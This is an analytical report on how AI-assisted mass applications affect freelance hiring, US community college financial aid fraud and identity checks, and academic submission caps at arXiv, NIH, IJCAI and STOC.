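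They then estimated how the score affected a client's choice, holding constant the price, the time of arrival, and the worker's country and reputation on the site. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another (a typical difference between proposals) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. The average winning price was $113.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
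|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Median time between opening the advert and applying | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Price cut with the same effect as a typical improvement in tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a typical improvement in reputation score | $28 | $46 |

The "after" figures, except for applications per job, cover jobs posted from late March 2024 onwards. The fall from $26 to $15 understates the change because scores had also become more spread out. Each point on the scale was worth about $9 before and $3 afterwards.

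Clients had good reason to value tailoring in the earlier period. A given worker wrote more tailored proposals when he spent longer on them, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Later, among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, those that took longer tended to score lower for tailoring. The score also stopped predicting whether a worker would complete the job.

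The friction that made this system work was very small. Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent about a minute and a half reading the advert and writing the proposal.

### Who lost when the signal disappeared

Comparing the two periods can't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI also changed what work clients wanted and how quickly freelancers could do it. Galdin and Silbert therefore used the earlier data to model the market and simulated what would happen if workers could compete only on price and their visible records.

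In the simulation, clients hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and the share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 1.5%. Workers as a group lost 4% of their surplus, the amount they earn above the lowest pay they would accept. Clients gained less than 1%, because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers.

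Able workers lost out because they tended to charge more. The model estimates that clients had been willing to pay $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. Once proposals no longer indicated ability, clients had little reason to choose the more expensive worker. Workers' visible records were a poor substitute, since they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

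These numbers depend on how the model defines ability. Galdin and Silbert infer it from the price a worker asks and the effort behind the proposal, so an excellent programmer who writes careless proposals would count as less able. The simulation also removes tailoring as a signal completely, whereas clients in 2024 still gave it some weight. The real loss to able workers could therefore be smaller than 19%.

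In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye also used data from Freelancer.com and agreed that cover letters had become less informative, but they found no evidence that wages or the overall rate of matches had changed. The difference on matches matters little, because Galdin and Silbert's simulation mostly changes who gets hired, and the fall in hiring is small enough to miss. The two papers do disagree about wages. The average winning price in Galdin and Silbert's data fell from $113 to $108, about as much as they simulated, but something other than the lost signal may have caused that.

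Cui and colleagues warn that the harm could be greater in labour markets where employers have fewer other signals about applicants and people can apply more freely. Most ordinary employers are in that position. For example, a graduate applying for a first job has no ratings from previous clients.

### What employers have added

In November 2026, Greenhouse published a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in Australia, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the US. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 57% had added another human interview in response to the flood. Greenhouse sells hiring software and promotes AI-run interviews, so it benefits if employers conclude that human interviews can't keep up.

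The international figure of 57% may also overstate how common the step is, because it may leave out employers who changed nothing. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) gives the figure for the UK and Ireland as 49% of employers who had changed their process, or about 44% of all employers there.

In an earlier Greenhouse survey of 665 US recruiters and hiring managers, which HR Dive reported in 2025, 39% of the hiring managers said they were holding more interviews in person to check that candidates were genuine. Tyler describes graduate employers who bring live interviews forward or drop video interviews because candidates read from AI scripts. Others close vacancies early or require applicants to complete a learning module before they can apply.

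Gartner's analysts recommended software that verifies identity, and The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn’t need to be the CIA* (2026) describes new identity checks in recruitment as a "depressing consequence" of the AI arms race. Such checks can catch an invented person, but they don't stop a real person from applying for 200 jobs. They may also help fraudsters, because an applicant who expects every employer to ask for a passport is easier to deceive. Scammers copied The Markup's logo, sent job seekers fake technical tests and a fake contract, and asked for their financial details.

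A submission cap would help with candidates who apply for several roles at the same company, which Tyler says employers now see more often. It would do little about automatic tools, because a person can send one application to each of 1,000 companies without reaching any company's limit. Only a job board or another shared platform could enforce a cap across employers.

An employer can also test candidates on real work. In ISE's 2026 survey, 47% of employers reported candidates using AI to complete online assessments, so employers can learn more from a supervised test than from one taken at home. Clients on Freelancer.com can split a job into parts and pay for each, so they can try out a worker on a small part first. Paid trials compensate applicants for their time, but employers can afford to offer them to only a few.

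### Whether extra interviews help

An extra interview barely discourages anyone from applying, because few applicants reach it. Chait says only three applications in 100 lead to an interview. If an interview takes an hour and a candidate's time is worth 20 euros an hour, a 3% chance of an interview adds only 60 cents to the average cost of applying. Interviewing every applicant would add the full 20 euros, but it would take a recruiter 254 hours for an average Greenhouse advert, or more than six working weeks.

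Extra interviews therefore help employers choose among shortlisted candidates but do nothing for applicants who are never interviewed. In the Greenhouse survey, 90% of employers believed they had turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or machine-written. This is only their impression, since employers rarely find out whether a rejected applicant was genuine.

Applications per UK graduate vacancy had been rising quickly, but went only from 140 in 2025 to 141 in 2026. In 2025, 79% of employers were redesigning or reviewing their recruitment because of AI, according to ISE. The new steps may not explain the slowdown, because early-career hiring also grew by 4% in 2026 after falling the year before, and more vacancies would hold the ratio down.

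There is little evidence on whether extra interviews lead to better hires. Greenhouse asked employers what they had done and what they believed, which can't show whether people who passed an extra interview did better at work. The evidence on delay is only slightly better. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) notes that another interview slows hiring, and Greenhouse's figures show that an average US role already takes 62 days to fill. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, found that the time and cost of hiring had risen over three years. But sorting through more applications also takes time, so extra interviews may account for only part of the delay.

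Candidates can also cheat in video interviews. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports that 66% of employers in ISE's survey had seen at least one graduate misuse AI during an interview. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, listens for a delay, a filler phrase and then unusually formal language, and ends the interview if he detects AI. Nervous people and people speaking a second language also pause and speak formally. The best argument for bringing back in-person interviews is that they make this kind of help much harder to use.

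### The cost to applicants

If employers interview five people in person for each job, an applicant with an equal chance each time would attend five interviews, on average, to get one job. If each takes half a day with travel, every round that employers add takes up two and a half days of the applicant's unpaid time. Someone in work has to take leave, and a carer has to find cover. The journey may be difficult for a disabled applicant, and someone applying for a remote job from another region may have to pay for a train or a flight.

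Employers can avoid these burdens by recruiting through people they know, but this puts people without contacts at a disadvantage. The Markup's own outreach worked well, but a good engineer who relied on Indeed had less than a day to see the advert. Tyler raises a similar concern that closing vacancies early can disadvantage some groups of candidates.

Some evidence of this shift comes from Freelancer.com. As tailoring lost value, clients gave more weight to reputation scores, and the value of a typical improvement in reputation rose from $28 to $46. Meanwhile, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards, so more applicants lacked the track record that clients were increasingly relying on.

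### Interviews run by AI

An AI interviewer could give every applicant a conversation without taking up recruiters' time, and 52% of the employers in Greenhouse's survey already use one. The best evidence is Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions, which was filling 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

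The researchers randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants who had passed an initial screen to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, together with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still in the job after 30 days, although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the main estimates leave out the group that had a choice and compare the 53,660 applications that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer.

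The later version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel finds no fall in the productivity of the people hired, which partly answers the objection that AI interviews led to more offers by making weak candidates look better. Their explanation is that recruiters got more useful information because the AI covered the same topics each time and still responded to individual answers, while human interviewers vary in what they ask.

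The AI saved less work than it might seem. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them as to review human-led ones. Customer service also suits the method unusually well, because the interview tests the speaking that the job requires. The experiment replaced a human interviewer with an AI after an initial screen, so it doesn't show what happens when an employer requires every applicant to do an AI interview.

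In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), an employer invited applicants to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes before a recruiter looked at their CVs. Only about 25% completed it. Recruiters who saw the AI's reports chose people with weaker CV scores but stronger AI-assessed skills. This shows that the interview gave recruiters information that was not in the CVs, but a higher score from the AI interviewer doesn't mean that someone will do better work.

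Losing three quarters of applicants cuts volume far more than an extra interview at the end of the process could. Those lost probably included people who had applied without much interest, but may also have included good candidates who had other offers, little free time or a dislike of talking to a machine. Applicants' views of AI interviews are mixed. Kitson reports that just 8% of British and Irish job seekers would turn down any interview run by AI, while in Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 46% wanted the option of a human interviewer and 34% had come away with a worse opinion of the employer.

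An interview with a recruiter takes as much of the employer's time as the candidate's, so the employer has a reason to invite only people with a real chance. An AI interview removes that reason. If all 254 applicants for an average Greenhouse job talked to the software for 15 minutes each, they would spend more than 63 hours in total, and the employer could reject almost all of them without anyone listening to their answers.

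## Colleges: showing identity documents to enrol

An extra interview does little about a real person who applies for 200 jobs in their own name, but many suspicious applicants to US community colleges don't exist, or don't know that somebody has applied for them. A college can catch these applications by asking for a face and an identity document that match, and since 2025 the federal government has required that check far more often.

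### Ghost students

A ghost student is a fake or stolen identity that a fraudster enrols in college to collect financial aid. Fraudsters usually target community colleges, which admit everyone who applies, and online classes, where students don't have to appear in person. According to The Hechinger Report, the fraudsters need to stay enrolled until the college pays out the aid, so they often hand in AI-generated work. The college takes its tuition from the aid and passes the rest to the student for living costs, so fraudsters can collect more where tuition is low.

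Administrators long blamed bots for most of this fraud. CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (May 2026) reports that staff now also see real people impersonating students, often with leaked or stolen names, birth dates and addresses. ABC News' *'It's appalling'* (2026) describes a Wisconsin man who learned from an investigator that someone had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name.

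### The losses in California

California's 116 community colleges report suspected fraud to the state chancellor's office. The table shows the office's figures, taken from CalMatters and, for all of 2024, from ABC30's *'Ghost Students'*.

| Period | Applications suspected of fraud | Aid paid to fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 20% | – |
| January 2024 | About 25% | – |
| All of 2024 | More than 31% | About $10 million federal, $3 million state |
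| Spring 2025 (losses for January to March) | 34% | Nearly $5.6 million federal, over $900,000 state |
| Spring 2026 | – | Just under $1.5 million federal, about $330,000 state |

An Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025) counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments, so colleges stopped more than four in five before enrolment. The $13 million lost is about $11 per fake application, which is still a good return if a program fills in the form.

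Shasta Scout's *Fake student aid* reports that these students received $3.2 billion in federal and state aid in a year. The loss is only about 0.4% of that, although nobody can count the fraud that colleges never noticed. Real students also lose places in classes they need to graduate.

### The federal identity rule

Students apply for federal aid with the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA). If the US Department of Education selects an application for verification, the college can't pay the student until the check is complete. The department resumed flagging suspected identity theft in February 2025. On 6 June its Federal Student Aid office, which runs the aid programmes, announced a wider check in *Significant Actions to Prevent Fraud through Identity Verification* (2025).

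The new rule required colleges to verify the identity of more first-time applicants that summer. Austin and Walter explain in *ED Announces Changes to V4/V5 Verification Requirements, Effective Immediately* that a selected student had to show an unexpired government photo ID to college staff. Students who couldn't come in person could show it on a live video call or to a notary. The department also stopped requiring a signed statement that the student would spend the aid on education. That made sense because a signature deters only people the authorities can find, and these fraudsters sign with someone else's name.

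The U.S. Department of Education expected the rule to affect about 125,000 students. In a December 2025 press release, it said that it had identified almost 150,000 suspect identities within the first week. The release doesn't give the number of students the department finally selected or the number of those who passed.

The rule was supposed to last until a permanent system arrived in autumn 2025, but the replacement started only on 26 April 2026. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes how it works. Software scores every applicant for fraud risk as they finish the form and puts them in one of four groups:

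- Low-risk applicants notice nothing.
- Moderate-risk applicants also proceed, but their college receives a warning and can decide to check them.
- High-risk applicants must show a government ID and take a picture of themselves on a live camera, in one sitting.
- Highest-risk applicants can't take the camera check, and the department rejects their form.

High-risk applicants who fail or skip the camera check are also rejected. Anyone rejected can still prove their identity to their college. The department ran the same software on the forms already filed for 2026–27 and selected about 300,000 for verification.

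Federal Student Aid's July guidance, *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026), keeps this system, whose background scoring works much like reCAPTCHA's. The 2025 rule singled out new applicants, but the current one uses the software to identify suspicious applicants.

### Steps by colleges and states

Colleges had their own checks, and Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026) recommends several. Macomb Community College can block both registration and aid while it reviews a suspicious account. University of Maryland Global Campus may ask for a photo ID, a live selfie, a notarised form, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card. If aid isn't ready for the first payment date, College of Eastern Idaho releases the money only after confirming attendance in every course during the first ten days.

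Colleges have a financial reason to be strict. Under the July 2026 guidance, a college that pays aid to a fraudster must return the money even if it had no warning. A college that wrongly turns away a real student loses much less, and most of the harm falls on the student. Federal rules somewhat limit how strict colleges can be, because a college can't refuse to process aid for a student it has admitted just because software flagged them.

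The governing board of California's community colleges voted in 2025 to require identity verification from all students, not only suspicious ones. By May 2026 only about half the colleges were doing it, partly because they had trouble verifying students under 18. The state planned to make it mandatory on 1 July.

The same board voted to explore an application fee of up to $10, but the chancellor's office later dropped the idea because fraud was falling and other measures seemed to work. A $10 fee would have taken nearly all of the $11 that fraudsters made on average from each fake application, at least if they paid with their own money instead of stolen cards. But if the 1.2 million fake applications were about 31% of the total, there were roughly 2.6 million honest ones, and the fee would have cost those applicants about $26 million, twice what the fraudsters stole.

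### Whether fraud fell

California's recorded losses in spring 2026 were about 72% below those of early 2025. The real fall is probably smaller, because colleges keep discovering old fraud. In 2025, Shasta Scout put federal losses for the first few months of that year at just over $3 million. A year later, CalMatters reported nearly $5.6 million for January to March 2025. If the 2026 figure grows by the same proportion, federal losses will still have roughly halved.

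Attempts fell more steeply in some places. The Los Rios district around Sacramento suspected 64% of its applications of being fraudulent in early 2025 and about 12% in spring 2026. Its spokesperson, Gabe Ross, credited better filtering in the state's application portal, federal support and local tools, and said it was hard to identify one cause. Universal identity checks can't explain much of the fall, since half of California's students hadn't done one.

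Colleges were recovering seats from fraudulent students before the June 2025 rule. In a news release, the Rancho Santiago Community College District (RSCCD) in Orange County reported that one of its two colleges had removed 2,406 fraudulent students from 8,409 seats by spring 2025. The college then moved 2,312 real students into 2,959 of those seats, about a third of the total. Staff found the fakes through teachers' reports and software that looks for suspicious patterns, and the district doesn't credit identity documents for the result.

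The federal figures are much larger and harder to check. The Department of Education claimed in December 2025 that it had prevented $1 billion in fraud since January, and in April 2026 it predicted savings of over $1 billion in the current aid cycle. Neither press release explains how the department calculated the figure. Spread over the 150,000 suspect identities, $1 billion would be about $6,700 each. The FBI told ABC News that it knew of 830,000 fraudulent aid accounts used to steal more than $130 million, or about $157 per account. The department may have assumed that nearly every suspect would otherwise have collected most of a year's aid.

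Officials in California reject the state's $171 million share of the claim. Jory Hadsell of the chancellor's office told CalMatters that the federal policy had no impact there, because most colleges were already checking IDs on video calls. Kiran Kodithala, whose company N2N sells fraud-detection software to the colleges, said there was "no basis for those numbers" and estimated that his own product had prevented over $34 million in fraud. He has a commercial interest in that estimate. Both figures are well above the $13 million known to have been stolen in 2024. Estimates of prevented fraud depend on what would have happened without the check, and some of the applications it stopped would have failed anyway.

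### Real students who don't finish

Nobody has published how many real students failed or abandoned the new identity check. The department suspects that the "vast majority" of rejected applications are fraudulent and expects that colleges will need to act on few of them. But thieves and real students who give up both leave a rejected form and no call to the college, so a low number of calls can't confirm that the software is accurate. If the department counts all the aid it didn't pay as fraud prevented, its savings will include aid for real students who gave up.

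The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* describes an audit that will examine whether the colleges' tools could deny admission to legitimate students, and how those students can prove who they are. In June 2026, the auditor expected to publish the audit that autumn.

Earlier research covers a different check, in which the department has for years selected some FAFSA applicants to prove mainly their income and assets. *FAFSA Fraud Checks Hit Low-Income Students the Hardest*, from the commercial admissions site GradPilot, summarises the findings. The department selected roughly a third of applicants, and more than 90% of those were eligible for Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students. About one in four selected students never finished the check and lost their aid, which researchers call "verification melt".

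That figure may overstate the harm from an identity check, because some of those students probably changed their minds about college for other reasons, and finding tax records takes longer than showing a driving licence. But an identity check could be worse for someone with no valid ID, who has to get one before the college will pay. The harm also depends on how often the software selects real students. If 90% of the 300,000 selected applications were fraudulent, 30,000 would belong to real students, and at a melt of one in four, 7,500 of them would lose their aid. If only 60% were fraudulent, 30,000 real students would lose it.

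GradPilot cites survey data in which 23% of adults in households earning under $30,000 had no driving licence. Other documents, including passports and tribal ID cards, also count, so the share with no acceptable ID is lower. The data come from research on voting, and nobody has measured that share among FAFSA applicants. School pupils taking college courses often have no government photo ID. SchoolHouse Connection's *Helping Students Navigate FAFSA Identity Verification* (2025) says that homeless young people living without a parent may struggle to get the documents.

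The camera check also requires a phone or tablet, which can be borrowed. An applicant whose ID isn't nearby can't pause the session and return later, so they have to go through their college. When the system started, applicants it wrongly rejected had to wait a week, because colleges couldn't clear rejections until 3 May.

A record 54.7% of high-school seniors had completed the FAFSA by 1 May 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive. The check had been running for only five days by then, so the figure is almost no evidence of the check's effect.

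### Why an identity check suits this fraud

An identity check deters fraud more in student aid than in most settings, because each identity can collect only one student's aid. An honest student proves their identity once and may receive thousands of dollars, while a fraudster running 1,000 ghost students needs 1,000 documents with faces to match. A stolen name and Social Security number are no longer enough.

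The fraud also seems to come from relatively few people. The FBI's 830,000 accounts have so far led to 47 investigations, although each may involve several suspects and the bureau says it is only getting started. Large numbers of people who each file once, such as the graduates who each send an employer one application, would all pass an identity check.

Because the payout is high, few honest students who have an ID will give up over a ten-minute check, but a good forgery or a paid stand-in is also worth buying. In San Diego, one suspicious applicant appeared on Zoom with a valid-looking ID that matched their face. Staff grew doubtful only because the person's logins jumped between Nairobi and Virginia. A commenter on Austin and Walter's article wrote that fraudsters had passed video calls many times at his institution, even without considering how well AI can fake a face.

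An identity check can't stop someone who enrols in their own name, collects the aid and never studies. Colleges look for these people by checking enrolment histories. The University of Arizona, for example, checks whether a student has signed up at several colleges only for the refund. Attendance checks also help, but an online student can pass them with AI-written work.

O'Connor and McWhinney (November 2026) reported in *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* that a college district near San Diego had moved some online classes to in-person teaching because of a suspected fraud ring. In-person classes are hard for fraudsters abroad to attend, but also for students who chose online classes because of a job or a child at home.

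## Research papers: submission caps, fees and author videos

An identity check would do little for academic journals, because most of their extra papers come from real researchers who sign their own names. Universities hire and promote partly by counting publications, which gives researchers good reason to submit more. Journals, conferences and funders have therefore tried capping submissions per person or asking authors to show that they understand their own work.

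### How fast submissions are growing

Josh Dahl runs ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to handle manuscripts. In a 2026 post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, he reported that journals using the system received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth the year before had been 17%. Submissions rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter in 2025, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

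The 81% increase amounts to only about 12 more papers for a journal that received 15. The group was also chosen for its low numbers in 2025, so it probably includes new journals and journals that had an unusually quiet year, which tend to grow anyway. Dahl says his data can't show how much of the growth comes from AI. But a dozen extra papers can still strain the smallest journals, which often rely on part-time editors.

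Editors are also rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection). Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections rose by 72% and all decisions by 43%. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49, so acceptances grew by only about 17%, and the great majority of the extra decisions were rejections.

The management journal Organization Science has more direct evidence about AI. Its *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that submissions have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch and attributes the rise to AI. The journal's task force ran the papers through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. According to *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), the number of papers with little or no AI text fell, so papers with more AI text account for more than the whole increase. However, in one test cited by Naito (2026) in *Flow-by-Flow*, widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than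 half of the essays by non-native English writers. Pangram probably made few such mistakes here, because it classified nearly all the journal's papers from before ChatGPT as human.

The task force also looked at why people submit more papers. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas published a list of 24 leading business journals, and some universities soon began sending those journals many more papers. The task force matched these universities with others that had published about as much before 2005 but had not reacted to the list. After ChatGPT's release, AI-written submissions rose more from the universities that had reacted. The analysis, which the task force calls imperfect, suggests that AI has the most effect where the pressure to publish was already strong.

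Editors at the journal spend time desk-rejecting most AI-written papers. They also get less help from reviewers, because over 30% of reviews now show some use of AI, and those reviews are harder to read and focus less on data and methods.

Researchers are also posting more preprints, papers they make public before a journal reviews them. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Some of them may have started using AI because they already had more to write up, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

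### arXiv's limits

Many of these preprints go to arXiv, a free server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is proper research, but they don't review it as a journal would. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). At the growth rate of the first eight years, the last figure would have been about 24,700.

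Moderators also find each paper harder to judge. *Flooded Zones Part 1* quotes Paul Ginsparg, who co-founded arXiv, as saying that people often can't recognise a worthless AI-written paper from its abstract, or even by skimming the full text. Data & Society describes a graph of his that shows a sharp rise in rejections since 2023.

arXiv added several steps before it limited everyone. In autumn 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. 404 Media reports that arXiv had received many that were little more than annotated bibliographies. According to The Decoder, authors must now show proof that a journal or conference has accepted such a paper, so somebody else does the reviewing. In January 2026 arXiv began to require an endorsement from an established author before a newcomer could post. As Gault (2026) explains, an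 academic email address had been enough until then.

In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI text that they clearly haven't checked, such as text containing an invented reference or a chatbot's offer to revise its summary. 404 Media reports that after the ban, arXiv will accept an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts supported the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The rule catches authors who leave careless mistakes in their papers, and better AI tools leave fewer of these mistakes.

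None of these steps limits an established author who submits many tidy papers. Submissions passed 30,000 in March 2026 and 40,000 in September. On 1 October arXiv capped submissions for everyone, which Boboris calls a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Each person may submit up to two new papers per calendar month and have up to three active submissions at a time. theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the limit of three dates from 2024, and that the monthly cap covers all subjects together. Rejected papers count towards the monthly cap, but papers withdrawn before arXiv announces them don't. New versions of old papers don't count either, though arXiv accepts only one a week after the fifth version.

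The cap of two papers a month applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The astrophysics blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will avoid it by taking turns to submit. Five co-authors can post ten papers a month this way, five times the limit for a researcher who works alone.

### Grant applications and conference fees

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research, has accepted no more than six applications per calendar year from each investigator. NIH explained that some people were sending very large numbers, in one case more than 40 in a single round, and that AI tools might be the reason. An application led by two investigators counts towards the limit for both, so they can't take turns submitting as arXiv's authors can. NIH also said that relatively few investigators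 sent more than six a year, so the cap can stop extreme cases but can't reduce the total by much.

IJCAI, a large AI conference, introduced a $100 fee per paper for 2026. It waived the fee if none of the authors appeared on any other submission, and said it would spend the money on supporting its reviewers. This kind of friction transfers value instead of destroying it. A $100 fee would deter someone who values an accepted paper at $2,000 only if they thought their chance of acceptance was below 5%. An accepted paper is probably worth much more to a researcher whose next job depends on it. The *Organization Science* task force suggests that journals also consider fees or yearly caps, because heavy submitters now use up reviewers' time without paying for it.

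Patent offices also charge for extra claims, so a more complex application costs more.

### An author on camera

STOC, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, added several steps at once for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI tools let people write papers that advance or solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors may send work that reviewers have no time for, and may be unable to answer basic questions about it on stage. The committee calls its rules experiments:

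- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Authors' names and papers are public.
- An author must record a video explaining each paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

STOC asks authors for a video talk of 20 to 30 minutes, with at least one listed author visible (*Author Video Instructions*). Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a person has to give the talk. A Zoom recording is good enough, and only the committee and its reviewers see the video. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

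An author spends much more time making a video than the committee spends watching it. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished video for the 2026 conference, though a plain recording of a prepared talk might take an afternoon. If the committee's 99 members shared out all the videos and watched each once, they would spend about seven hours apiece. Most will spend less, because they can skip a video unless they doubt that the authors understand their paper.

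These steps measure different things, and each leaves a gap.

| Step | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's two papers a month | Volume per person who submits | Co-authors can take turns |
| NIH's six applications a year | Volume per lead investigator | Six weak applications are still allowed |
| IJCAI's $100 fee | Whether a further paper is worth the price to its authors | A well-funded group can pay for many |
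| arXiv's endorsement | Whether an established author will vouch for a newcomer | Later papers in the same field need no endorsement |
| STOC's public names and papers | Willingness to be seen | Some authors don't mind being seen with weak work |
| STOC's video | Understanding, in part | An author can rehearse a script that AI wrote |

Of submission caps, fees and author videos, only the videos test understanding, and they do so imperfectly because nobody questions the speaker. A short live conversation would be a better test, but the committee would have to schedule and attend every one.

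### Counting without a comparison group

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October 2026, the first month of its cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of roughly 3% a month over the previous two years and by up to 5% a month since March, so the cap appears to have made little difference in October. But one month is weak evidence, and nobody knows what the total would have been without the cap.

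The monthly total is also a poor measure of this cap. In a statement quoted by Gault, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. The cap could stop those authors and barely change the total. arXiv could check by comparing people who sent three or more papers a month before October with people who sent one or two, whom the cap hardly affects. If the first group's papers reappeared under co-authors' accounts, the cap would have failed. September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, and a fall in tickets or rejections would be a better sign than a fall in volume.

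It is also unclear whether STOC's rules limited its growth. Its public list showed 1,665 papers in early November, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, but they usually close to submissions before STOC, in July and September, and AI tools improved in the meantime.

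The five-paper limit constrains some people, since one author appears on five of the first 40 papers on the list. Most authors are well below it. The list predates the 16 November video deadline, after which the conference treats any paper without a video as withdrawn. The number of withdrawals will be the first measure of the video requirement's effect, although it will include papers by honest authors who ran out of time.

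Different institutions' rules can also conflict. One version of the STOC call for papers required authors to put every submission on arXiv before the deadline, but arXiv's cap would have made this difficult for anyone submitting three or more papers alone. The organisers eventually posted the papers themselves. FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is surveying its community about changing its review process, and *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is open for responses until 4 January 2027.

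### When the extra submissions are good

A cap blocks an author's sixth paper whether it is worthless or important. This mattered less when people who submitted far more than their colleagues were usually submitting weak work. But the STOC committee acknowledges that AI can now help solve important open problems, so one person may have six good papers.

Avasthi (2026) argues against arXiv's cap. A researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can go from a question to a result in days, she argues, so a limit based on volunteers' time holds back the people who work fastest. Since arXiv blames a small share of authors, she thinks it should act against them. She points out that submissions to its AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years while the total only doubled, yet the cap covers every subject. In place of the cap, she would give quick treatment to papers that link their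 claims to data, code and a record of how the work was done, and use software to check whether the results follow from them.

The quality of AI-assisted submissions can change quickly, as it did at curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. A small team maintains curl, which runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who reported genuine security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 because the team was spending its time on AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. He said that more than 15% of reports had once been genuine, but fewer than 5% were in 2025. Ending the payments reduced what a report could earn, rather than making reports harder or more expensive to submit.

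A few months later Stenberg wrote that the worthless reports had almost disappeared. Reports were arriving faster than before, most people were using AI to find the flaws, and the share of reports that described real flaws had recovered to about its old level. Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only guessing, but AI tools had also become much better at finding flaws. The maintainers still had too much work, because so many of the reports were now correct. A cap on reports would have reduced their workload but left real flaws in the software for attackers to find.

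Caps make more sense for papers than for security flaws. A maintainer can often confirm a flaw by reproducing it, whereas a reviewer may need days to judge a paper. Naito argues for limiting what reaches human reviewers, but only in fields where no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct. Delay also does less harm to an arXiv paper than to a flaw report, because the author can post a third paper the next month or put it on a personal website in the meantime. NIH's cap is harsher, because an investigator with a seventh good idea has to wait until the next year.

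A submission cap can also raise quality if authors hold back their weaker papers. But authors who don't understand the papers an AI system has written for them can't reliably tell which ones are weaker. This is a good reason to combine a cap with a test of understanding, as STOC has done.

arXiv could also aim its cap better without new software. It already prevents anyone from having more than three papers active at once. If only rejected papers counted towards the monthly limit, an author whose papers kept passing could continue, while one whose papers kept failing would soon have to stop. Moderators would have to read more papers than under the present rule, but they would spend the extra time on authors with a good record.

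### Newcomers and poorer institutions

arXiv's endorsement rule falls entirely on newcomers. A doctoral student whose supervisor posts there regularly can get an endorsement in a day. An independent researcher, or someone at a university where nobody uses arXiv, has to ask a stranger, and strangers have become more cautious about vouching for people they don't know. The rule tests whether somebody has contacts as much as whether their work is sound.

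The monthly cap is hardest on people who work alone. Avasthi mentions students posting the chapters of a thesis and laboratories that finish three papers after two years' work. A yearly cap of 24 papers would allow the same total and be easier on them, and the limit of three active submissions would still stop a bulk sender from posting all 24 at once. Rejected papers count toward the cap, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of a lone author's allowance for that month.

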